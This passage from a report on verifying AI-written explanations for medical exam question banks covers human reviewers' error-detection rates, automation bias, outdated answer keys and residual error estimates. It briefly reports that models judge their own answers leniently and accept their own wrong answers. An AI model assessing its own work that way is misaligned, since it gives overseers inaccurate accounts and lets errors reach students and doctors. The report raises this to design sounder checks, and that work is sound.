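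A checker related to the writer may also have learned the same errors. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the cancer answers, so an error it learned in training could go uncaught. Comparing answers with guideline passages reduces this risk, but only if the search finds the right passages. Models judge their own answers leniently, which is a good reason to use a checker from a different company, although none of these studies measured how many more errors that would find. It is also unclear how much newer models would help, since there seem to be no tests yet of GPT-5.4's successors as medical fact-checkers.

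Conclusions about the patient in the exam question are even harder to check. The cardiology checker does not test them, because it labels any inference about an individual patient as impossible to check against a guideline. The cancer checker compares them with the question and the guidelines, but in the metformin example from the previous section, it would have to search for kidney disease, which the explanation does not mention.

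## What can human reviewers catch?

Human reviewers can judge whether the conclusion suits the patient in the question and whether the explanation leaves out something important, which automatic checkers mostly can't do. They are less reliable at noticing errors in fluent text. In one study, two doctors who knew they were looking for errors caught about 70% to 80% of them. In another, junior clinicians caught 16%. No published study seems to have tested editors whose only task is to check exam explanations with the sources open, so these figures are a rough guide to what a publisher should expect.

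### Reviewing one explanation

For the chest-pain example from the first section, a thorough review would have five steps.

1. **Confirm the key.** The reviewer answers the item before looking at the key or the explanation. If the reviewer does not choose B, a second specialist looks at the item.
2. **Open each source.** The reviewer follows both links and finds the sentences about troponin.
3. **Compare each statement with its passage.** If the explanation says that hospitals take the second sample one to three hours after the first, the guideline has to give the same interval.
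4. **Test the conclusion.** The reviewer asks whether this man really needs a second test, and whether anything in his history would change the answer.
5. **Look for omissions.** The reviewer goes through options A and C and checks that a student who chose either would learn why it was wrong. For a drug, the reviewer also asks when a doctor must not give it.

Nobody seems to have timed all five steps, and the published times are for quicker kinds of review. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, six specialists needed 15 person-hours to review 100 AI-written questions. If all six read every question, each spent about a minute and a half per question. The pharmacology teachers took 2.8 minutes to review the feedback on a four-question quiz, compared with 8.5 minutes to mark a quiz and write the feedback themselves. *Leveraging Large Language Models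 to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education* (Gholami, Mummert and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of less than five minutes to validate and edit a question. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, gives an average of 4.5 minutes of editing for AI drafts of clinical notes.

These times leave little room for reading sources. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each 500-word passage, steps 2 and 3 alone take six minutes for an explanation with three links. Allowing one more minute to answer the item and two to check the conclusion and omissions brings the total to nine minutes. At that rate, reviewing the 17,843 Polish items would take about 2,700 hours, more than twice the estimate based on the American course directors' four minutes.

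Rewriting a bad explanation takes even longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts of replies to patients with real replies and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would writing the reply. A publisher may therefore do better to generate a new explanation than to repair a poor one sentence by sentence.

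### How many errors do doctors notice?

The best results come from doctors whose only job was to look for errors. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had annotators add one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment, to about half of a set of clinical texts. Most of the texts came from medical exam questions, and the annotators added errors to these by writing a wrong answer option into the patient's story as if it were a fact. Two doctors then checked 569 texts without knowing which contained errors. One classified 80% of the texts correctly, and the other 72%.

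The two doctors flagged about 81% and 71% of the texts with errors, based on their detection rates for each type of error, weighted by how common that type was. Each doctor also correctly identified the sentence containing the error in about two-thirds of these texts.

One text gave aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as the diagnosis for a 23-year-old man who collapsed while pitching. Both doctors recognised that his symptoms fitted hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. This kind of error would have been hard to catch with an automatic support check.

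The doctors also raised many false alarms. If half of the texts they saw were correct, as in the full collection, their accuracy implies that they flagged about 22% and 28% of the correct ones. If three of 100 explanations were wrong, doctors like these would flag two or three of the errors and more than 20 correct explanations. An editor with the sources open could dismiss many of the false alarms, but this would take time.

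Less experienced doctors did much worse on a similar task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, showed 137 Chinese trainees in general practice GPT-4o's answers to exam questions, with explanations. Half the answers were flawed. The trainees marked each one as correct, incorrect or uncertain, in supervised groups so they could not look anything up. At the median, they accepted 86% of the sound answers and 74% of the flawed ones. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between correct and incorrect.

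The material in Zhou and colleagues' study is very similar to a question bank's, but an editor has the sources and the answer key, which the trainees did not. Experts found flaws in 87 of GPT-4o's 386 answers. In 74 of those, the model had chosen the wrong option, which anyone with the key would have spotted immediately. The other 13 reached the right option with a faulty explanation. These are the errors an editor most needs to find, but Zhou and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for them.

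Experienced doctors can also miss most errors when they have another job to do. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Like an editor, the physicians could change the text and had to approve it. But they were also trying to answer a patient's question, while an editor can concentrate on whether the text is true.

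The lowest detection rate comes from a study that npj Digital Medicine published in September 2026. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians found none. They did not find more when the clinical stakes were higher. An editor who isn't also caring for a patient should do better, although nobody has measured by how much. The finding about stakes is still worrying for a publisher because it suggests that reviewers who miss small errors cannot be relied on to notice dangerous ones.

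| Study | Readers | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors | Find the error, if any, in a clinical text | About 81% and 71% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Edit AI replies to patients | 33% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 137 trainees in general practice | Judge AI answers without references | 26% |
| npj Digital Medicine study | Junior clinicians | Assess AI information in simulated encounters | 15.8% |

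The readers, the tasks and the errors all differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap between 16% and 81%. The errors in the first study may have been easier to spot. A third of its texts came from real hospital notes, and each error planted in those had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

The material in at least two of these studies also contained far more errors than a publisher would expect. Half of the trainees' answers and about half of the clinical texts were flawed. Errors that frequent give a reader reason to stay alert, but an editor who has approved 40 good explanations in a row may well read the next one less carefully. There is little other evidence to fill these gaps. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical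 studies.

### Automation bias

Some readers miss an error because they don't know the medicine, and others because they defer to the machine despite knowing it. The latter is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own knowledge or the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

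That review describes a radiology study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Part of this gap may be due to the help that correct suggestions gave, and part to the difficulty of the images.

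A trial published in NEJM AI in April 2026 tested automation bias with a language model. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could use or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

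The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases where the recommendations were sound, the physicians must have been right in only about 62% of the other three:

$$2 \times 76.1\% - 90.5\% \approx 62\%$$

The errors caused the physicians to miss the correct diagnosis in nearly three out of ten of the affected cases. Like the mammogram study, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without any advice.

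Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. An editor has to read the AI's text, which could make automation bias stronger. But an editor also starts by assuming the text may be wrong, while the physicians wanted help with a diagnosis, so the bias could instead be weaker. The trial shows that trained physicians are susceptible to automation bias, but the size of the effect may be quite different for editors.

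The trial also doesn't show whether a publisher should train reviewers in AI literacy. Ashoo writes that such training made no difference to the bias, but every physician in the trial had received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that trainees who used AI more frequently were stricter in judging its answers, although few participants used it often.

Making AI explanations easier to check may help more than warning people about errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that adding reasons for an AI's decision does not consistently reduce this tendency and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. An exam explanation is a list of reasons for an answer, so a reviewer would do better to check it against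 the source than to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

### Experts editing machine-written questions

Expert reviewers reject or change many AI-written exam questions. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, reviewers discarded 25% of 260 questions, edited 33% and kept 42% unchanged. They discarded 42% of the clinical microbiology questions. McLin and colleagues report that their experts found 17 of GPT-4o's 100 anatomy questions unusable, mainly because of factual errors, and that only 33 needed no revision.

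The Hong Kong specialists who spent 15 hours on 100 questions found factual errors in 6 of GPT-4o's questions and 4 of the human ones. They also found that 11 AI-written questions and one human question had either several correct answers or none. These results are encouraging for the first step of a review, which is confirming the answer key. However, the specialists knew which questions were written by AI and may have examined those more critically.

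None of these studies reports a sensitivity, because nobody rechecked the approved questions for errors the reviewers had missed. For speech-recognition software, which types what a doctor dictates, *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result is much better than those in the studies of AI-written text, perhaps because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's false statement usually does. *For the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to find, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

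Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4o write exam questions using excerpts from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's 13-volume textbook series, along with the academy's writing guidelines and sample questions. Ten ophthalmologists then rated 64 of these questions and 57 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The median score was 9 out of 10 for both sets. The human-written questions had gone through several rounds of expert review, but Gholami and colleagues describe no editing of the AI questions before the ratings, so the study did not test expert editing of AI questions. It suggests that a model with good sources can write questions that experts like, but it does not show that the experts would have caught any errors.

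The ophthalmologists hardly agreed on which questions were good. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 for the AI questions and 0.07 for the human ones, barely better than chance. When nearly all the scores are high, small differences in taste can produce figures like these. Gholami and colleagues also report a moderate intraclass correlation of 0.63, another measure of how consistent the ratings were. The two results are compatible if the 0.63 describes the average of all ten ratings, because an average is much more stable than one person's score. In that case, the reliability *r* of a single reviewer would follow from

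$$\frac{10r}{1 + 9r} = 0.63, \qquad r \approx 0.15$$

A publisher should not accept or reject a question because one expert gave it a high or low score.

Editors can also miss faults that only appear when people answer the questions. Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, had ChatGPT-5.1 write 30 questions, which clinician-educators edited for accuracy, local guidelines and a defensible answer key. When 73 doctors took a test, the edited questions were worse than 30 human-written ones at separating strong candidates from weak ones. On six of the AI questions, compared with three of the human ones, candidates who did well on the rest of the test were less likely to choose the answer marked correct. This can happen when an option is ambiguous or the answer key is doubtful. The doctors rated the two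 sets as equally clear and relevant, so the problem was not obvious to them.

### Ways to organise the review

No study compares students with specialists at checking exam explanations. The mammogram study shows that experience helps, but even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often. Comparing statements with their source passages requires careful reading more than clinical experience, so it seems reasonable to give that task to students. Specialists could then spend their time checking the answer key, the conclusion and the omissions, which only they can do.

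A second reader should catch more errors, although none of these studies tested one reader against two. The patient-message study allows a rough estimate. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average of two-thirds means that few errors had many more misses than that. If 13 physicians missed an error, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen physicians caught it is

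$$1 - \frac{13}{20} \times \frac{12}{19} \approx 59\%$$

One physician would catch such an error 35% of the time. Three would catch it 75% of the time, but only if they check separately and the publisher follows up on every problem that any of them raises. A majority vote would discard many of the errors that only one reader noticed. The publisher also needs someone to settle disagreements by looking at the evidence, because they are common in this kind of work. Reviewers disputed credibility in the Polish validation, and the study by Kim and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.51 for truth.

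The Hong Kong reviewers judged the questions independently, then met to resolve their differences. This order is sensible because a second reader who sees the first one's approval before reading might defer to it, out of the same tendency that leads people to follow a machine. The study did not test whether the order mattered.

Reviewers can also find faults in AI-written material without knowing who wrote it. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, blinded assessors reviewed tasks for a practical exam with simulated patients. They found only one of GPT-4o's five tasks ready to use, compared with all five written by teachers. Mixing in some human-written explanations would give a publisher a fair comparison, but reviewers who don't know that a text is AI-written cannot watch for a model's typical mistakes.

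Better evidence supports having reviewers answer the item first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which clinicians using AI to diagnose skin conditions deferred to it more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. A reviewer of exam explanations could also note the main points that a good explanation should contain before reading the AI's version. In the metformin example, a specialist who had written "check kidney function" would be much more likely to notice that it was missing from the explanation. Nobody has tested this method for finding omissions, but it takes only a minute or so per item.

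A publisher can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Lasik and colleagues did something similar when they used control items to exclude an unreliable expert. Researchers have also planted errors to test doctors, but none of these studies tested planting them as a routine part of editing. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including omissions and wrong conclusions. The publisher's software must remove them afterwards, or students will see the ones reviewers missed.

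Using a checklist is common advice. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* recommends a panel of two to four experts and a checklist for AI-written questions. The checklist covers, for example, whether the question contains unnecessary information and whether the options are all of the same kind. These checks are useful for exam questions, but they don't establish whether an explanation is true.

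A checklist for explanations would need a line for each statement, with a verdict and the source sentence that supports it. Overall ratings hid errors in Cecil and Freedman's study, which is a good reason to prefer a checklist to a single score. Nobody has compared the two methods on exam explanations, so it is unknown whether a checklist catches more errors.

Asking for the supporting sentence would also protect correct text from reviewers' mistaken changes. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that when AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to check its work made the results worse. Highly trained experts, including physicians, were especially likely to override the AI. The two doctors in the *MEDEC* study flagged a quarter of the correct texts, so an editor who rewrites every doubtful sentence from memory could introduce more errors than the model made. If every correction must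 cite a source, as the original statement did, a second reader can check the editor's changes too.

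## How are outdated questions, keys and sources found and removed?

An item that was correct when written can be outdated by the time a student studies it. Examining bodies withdraw some of these items, but apparently far fewer than the pace of medical change would suggest, so a publisher has to look for the rest. Having several strong models answer every item without the key takes little effort and helps find doubtful keys. It has found very few outdated ones so far, perhaps because the models were trained on the same outdated medicine.

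### Who marks a question as outdated?

In Poland, the people who write exam questions also disqualify outdated ones. The Medical Examination Centre (CEM, from its Polish initials) runs the PES and publishes past exams. Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues collected these exams for *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) and reported that question writers had disqualified some questions because of errors or changes in medical knowledge. In some answer files, an X replaces the letter of an annulled question. CEM's website also lets anonymous visitors comment on each question, but the researchers ignored the comments because nobody seemed to moderate them and many looked unprofessional.

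CEM marks very few questions as outdated. The researchers excluded 108 of the 8,640 questions (1.3%) in the latest PES exams for 72 specialties, and 88 of 4,400 (2%) from the LEK, the exam Polish medical graduates take to get their licence. Both counts include questions with pictures, so the share marked as outdated is even lower. The LEK papers go back to 2008 and should contain plenty of outdated medicine, which suggests that CEM rarely reviews old exams.

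Physicians can find bad answer keys by reviewing disputed answers. In the study by Lasik and colleagues, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one human expert had disagreed with seven AI judges. In three cases (4%), the official key contradicted current medical knowledge. Bad keys are probably more common among disputed answers than among answers in general.

Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych (CEM) maintains the LEK more visibly, because it has drawn 70% of the questions from a public database since 2022. Its *Database of questions for the Medical Final Examination (LEK)* lists a last-updated date for each field of medicine, mostly 21 May 2026. In May 2026, the dates in its *Database of questions for the Medical-Dental Final Examination (LDEK)* were much older, either December 2023 or June 2024. A publisher can't tell from a date for a whole field which questions changed, or whether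 anyone reviewed the others.

PES questions stay secret until the exam. In 2021, CEM's director argued that the law allowed their release only after five years, according to Okręgowa Izba Lekarska w Łodzi's *W sprawie pytań do PES*. Under that rule, publishers would have had access only to questions that were at least five years old.

Other examiners keep better records. Łukasiewicz – WIT, a Polish institute that tests operators of construction machinery, publishes a change log with a date and version number for every change. Its *Arkusz zmian* (2026) shows that on 9 March 2026 the institute withdrew a question about what to do first when helping an accident victim and corrected one word in a question about hydraulic hammers. The log doesn't give reasons, but a publisher's software could read it and withdraw the same question that day.

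In *Odpowiedzi do złożonych zastrzeżeń do pytań testowych* (2024), examiners at Jagiellonian University Medical College in Poland answer students' objections to an exam one at a time, giving reasons and stating whether each objection changed the key. One student objected to a question about randomisation. The examiners replied that the purpose of randomisation is not to split people into two equal groups, which can be done by much simpler means, and did not change the key. A question bank could answer its users' complaints in the same way, which would be more useful than CEM's unmoderated comments.

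### How fast does medical advice change?

*Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* took 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines of 2008 and 2009, on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that after about four to five years, 25 of them (22%) potentially needed an update. The average follow-up was 4.6 years. If the rate was constant, the share after four years would be

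$$1 - \left(\frac{88}{113}\right)^{4/4.6} \approx 20\%$$

or about 5% a year.

A recommendation that may need an update may still be right. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a research protocol, counts a recommendation as obsolete from the day the first important new study bearing on it (a "key reference") appears. But the guideline's authors might read that study and keep their advice.

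Advice on a new disease changes much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* tracked 1,182 recommendations from continuously updated guidelines. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median treatment recommendation lasted only 354.

Guidelines can also lag behind the evidence. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* describes seven intensive-care treatments that guidelines recommended or suggested after a successful trial at one hospital. Guidelines have since dropped two of them but still suggest the other five, even though larger trials found no clear effect on deaths. If the examiners follow the guidelines, they will still treat the key to a question about one of those five as correct.

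At a rate of 5% a year, about 20% of the recommendations behind a four-year-old question bank may need an update. Many items test anatomy or the recognition of a disease, which change slowly. If half of the 17,843 Polish items each depend on one recommendation, about 1,800 depend on one that may need an update. If a quarter of those updates changed which option was best, about 450 keys (2.5%) would be wrong. The half and the quarter are guesses, but 450 is far more than the 37 items that the Polish team's filters seem to have removed, some of which had pictures.

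Explanations probably go out of date faster than keys. If a guideline changes only a drug's dose, the key to a question about which drug to give is still correct, but an explanation that includes the old dose is now wrong. The medical knowledge in a question is also older than the exam date suggests, because examiners write questions from existing guidelines, which are based on even earlier literature searches.

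### Defending an outdated key

An outdated question is more dangerous when a model has to justify the answer key. Suppose an old exam asks when to repeat a normal troponin test, and the key is "after six to twelve hours", the outdated advice from the first section. The publisher's library contains both the old textbook and a current guideline. A system like the Polish one would handle this question as follows.

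1. The language model sees the key and writes a search query about repeating troponin after six to twelve hours.
2. The search ranks the old textbook above the guideline, because its wording is closer to the query.
3. The model, under instructions to justify the key, repeats the textbook's advice and links to it.
4. A support check compares the sentence with the passage and approves it.
5. An automatic fact-checker searches the same library for the sentence and may well find the same textbook.

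The student then reads an outdated answer with a genuine source.

The guideline might still be among the ten passages, and the model then has to choose between its instructions and the better source. Kaczmarek and colleagues had reviewers score whether explanations relied on newer and stronger sources, with guidelines and textbooks generally ranked above single studies and case reports. Reviewers gave this score only when they noticed a conflict between sources, which was rare. They also took marks off an explanation that contradicted the answer marked correct, unless that answer was controversial. An explanation that warned students about a bad key could therefore lose marks if the reviewer didn't know the key was bad.

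A simple improvement would be to let the model flag a key that the passages contradict instead of making it justify the key. The system would still need to retrieve the contradicting passage, so it should run a second search using the question without the key.

### Answering without the key

A publisher can also have models answer each item before they see the key, then send a reviewer the items where their answers differ from it. The best evidence on this method is in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). Twelve models from six companies answered 3,076 questions from four public collections, three of exam-style questions and one of questions about research abstracts. All twelve disagreed with the key on 107 questions (3.5%), and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the keys.

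| Questions | Audited | Wrong key | Outdated key | Alternative answer | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor found fault with 61% of the questions that every model missed, compared with 13% of those that divided the leading models. A reviewer should therefore start with the questions that every model missed. There may be very few of these. In the two collections closest to a commercial question bank, one from the US licensing exam and one from an online bank, all twelve models missed only 17 of 1,576 questions. Running all twelve models on the full set cost about $60, so running them on the 17,843 Polish items would cost around $350.

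No clinician confirmed the auditor's verdicts, and as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, models trained on similar data can share a mistake. In two other audits, people checked the results. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. They confirmed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam and none in two others. The other rechecked questions included hard ones and ones that depended on an image. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automatic audit flagged answers to medical calculations, and physicians agreed with all seven flags they reviewed. With only seven reviews, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 60%.

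This test can't find a bad key that the models agree with. The auditor found no faults in a sample of 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model had answered correctly, but with a sample that small, up to about 5% of the 1,448 could still have a bad key. The auditor may also have missed errors that it shares with the other models.

Outdated keys are especially likely to be missed, and the collections may contain more than the three the audit found. A model that has seen an old question and its key online may repeat the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions before. This is probably less of a problem for the PES. When Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from 2023, they found 36 of 194 LEK questions with the correct answer,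 but no PES questions with the correct answer.

The number of false alarms depends on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o matched the key on 75% of the PES questions that Grzybowski and colleagues tested, so on its own it would flag about 4,400 of the 17,843 items. A model as accurate on these items as GPT-5.2 was on the Spanish exams would flag about 940. The models should see the answer options, because average accuracy on the exam-style questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study fell from 82% to 51% without them.

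Comparing a model's answers across languages could also reduce the false alarms. Grzybowski and colleagues suggest that an answer is probably uncertain if it changes when the question is asked in another language. On LEK questions, GPT-4o's answers differed from the key about 10% of the time in Polish, but it chose the same wrong option in both Polish and English only 6% of the time. It seems better to review those consistent mismatches first.

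### Reviewing a disputed key

To check a disputed key, a publisher could copy the procedure in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), in which at least three people reviewed each question. Reviewers first answered without seeing the key and could choose several options or none. They then saw the key and said whether they had changed their minds. If a reviewer's final answer still left out the keyed option, this counted as a key error. If it included more than one option, the question counted as ambiguous.

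Some faults can be found without a specialist. Medical students working on *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a question about which cranial nerve is involved in chewing because its key contradicted basic anatomy. A physician who read samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that nobody could answer, including one that referred to a missing photograph and one whose options were only the letters A to D. A publisher can have students or junior staff remove such questions first, so that specialists review only the real medical disputes.

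When reviewers confirm that a key is outdated, the publisher can retire the question or correct the key and add a note about the change. Retiring the question is safer if the examiners haven't acknowledged the error, because a student who learns the corrected answer could lose a mark if the old question comes up again on the exam.

### Old editions, retracted papers and invented references

Old sources need to be removed from the library along with old items. A medical library often keeps several editions of a guideline or textbook, and a search by relevance may return any of them. Differences between editions caused some of the flags in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues.

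Retracted papers are harder to spot. Journals retract papers because of serious errors or misconduct, but a copy that a publisher saved before the retraction still looks normal, so a support check will keep approving statements based on it. PubMed labels retracted papers, so software can regularly check the library against those labels. A textbook chapter that relies on a retracted trial is more difficult to find because the chapter has no such label.

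A real paper can also cite studies that don't exist. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) reports an automatic check of 97 million references in biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A manual check suggested that 91% of the references classified as fabricated really were, but the study did not measure how many the automatic check missed.

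If a publisher added 1,000 papers from early 2026 to its library, about four would contain an invented reference. The risk is small, but a support check would miss it. If one of those papers included a claim that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cited an invented trial, an explanation that repeated the claim and linked to the paper would pass, because the paper does contain the claim. To avoid this, the publisher could accept a paper as a source only for its own results and require a link to the original study for anything else.

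### When a guideline changes

The publisher needs to record each document's type, edition, publication date and status (current, replaced or retracted). For a guideline, it should also record the date of the last literature search, because a guideline from 2026 may be based on a search from 2024. The search program can then leave out replaced and retracted documents. It should sort the rest by type first and then by date, because sorting by date alone would put a new case report above a slightly older guideline. Even a new textbook may still contain older advice than a current guideline.

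The publisher also needs to store the exact passage and edition that each link refers to. When a new edition of a guideline comes out, the publisher can then find the explanations that need another review.

1. Software lists every explanation that links to the old edition.
2. It pairs each cited passage with the corresponding passage in the new edition and sets aside those with the same wording.
3. An editor reads the remaining pairs and decides whether the advice has changed. If a passage has disappeared, the editor treats it as changed.
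4. The publisher hides the affected items until a specialist has reviewed the key and the explanation.

In a similar comparison done for research, four reviewers took the strongest recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines and looked for the corresponding recommendations in the next edition (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014).

If 200 explanations cite the old edition and the advice has changed for a fifth of them, specialists have to review 40 explanations. That would take six hours at the nine minutes each estimated in the previous section. A publisher could hardly monitor the research itself. The Spanish study had to retrieve 39,136 references to find 69 that mattered, or one in 567.

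This system will miss an explanation that repeats the old advice but links to another source, such as a textbook. The publisher should also search the question bank for the topic of each changed recommendation. A regular review can catch some of the outdated items that the search misses. At 5% a year, about 10% of recommendations may need an update after two years. A publisher that considers this too many would have to check its guideline-based items more often than every two years. Items about the treatment of a new disease would need checking at least once a year.

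## How many errors remain after checking, and how would a publisher know?

The residual error rate is the share of released explanations that still contain an error after all checks. To estimate it, a publisher needs people to reread a random sample of finished explanations and count the wrong ones. Kaczmarek and colleagues report average scores for their 219 validation explanations but no count of serious errors, which can't be worked out from an average. For example, 100 explanations would average 3.57 out of 4 for accuracy if 57 scored four and 43 scored three, and there might be no serious errors among them. The average would be the same if 85 scored four, one scored three and 14 scored one, but those 14 would be complete failures.

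The spread of their scores rules out both extremes, but the earlier estimate that 3% to 15% scored 2 or less does not measure how many contain serious errors, because an explanation full of vague sentences could get a 2 and an otherwise good one with a single dangerous dose could get a 3. A publisher therefore has to define a serious error before the review begins, for example as a statement that might lead a doctor to harm a patient or a student to learn the wrong answer.

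### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers read 219 random explanations and find no serious errors. Some of the unread explanations could still be wrong. If a share *p* of all explanations is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones include no wrong one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

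The 3 in this rule appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

Reviewers found no serious errors in 219 explanations, which gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the rate of such errors. At that rate, a collection of 17,843 could still contain up to about 240 explanations with a serious error. The last column below assumes that a thorough review takes nine minutes per explanation, as estimated earlier.

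| Explanations read, none seriously wrong | Upper bound | Possible errors in 17,843 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 870 | 9 hours |
| 219 | 1.4% | 240 | 33 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 90 | 90 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 450 hours |

A single serious error among the 219 would raise the bound to just over 2%, and two would raise it to almost 3%.

These figures hold only for a random sample of the whole collection. The Polish validation covered about ten items from each of 22 of the collection's 46 specialties, so even a perfect result would give no information about the other 24. It would also give little information about any single specialty, because ten explanations with no errors found still leave an upper bound of about 26% on that specialty's error rate.

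### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose 5% of the 17,843 explanations are wrong (about 892), and the publisher runs two checks that each catch half of the errors. If the checks' misses are independent, the second check catches half of what the first one missed, and 1.25% (about 223) are still wrong. If both checks miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new, and 2.5% (about 446) are still wrong.

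Checks tend to miss the same errors because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the 892 errors are easy and each check catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each check catches 10%. Each check still catches half of all errors, but two checks together miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, which leaves about 366 wrong explanations. A third check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 326, compared with 112 if the checks missed errors independently.

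Checks can also share a cause of failure, such as the same outdated textbook or a gap in the same library.

Language models share many of their errors, even when different companies make them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If the misses of the two checks above had the same correlation, the chance that both miss an error would be

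$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.56 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.39$$

and about 348 wrong explanations would remain. This is only a rough guide, since comparing two answers is a different task from finding errors in one.

It is unclear how much a publisher gains by choosing a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The evidence against letting a model check its own text is stronger. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without being told which model had written them. They were consistently more likely to accept their own.

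In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models and small open models shared very few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Yet a panel that mixed them was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A different kind of check helps only if it is also good at finding errors. For exam explanations, combining a check of the links with a specialist who answers the question before seeing the explanation probably makes more sense than adding another fact-checker.

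### When the reviewers miss errors too

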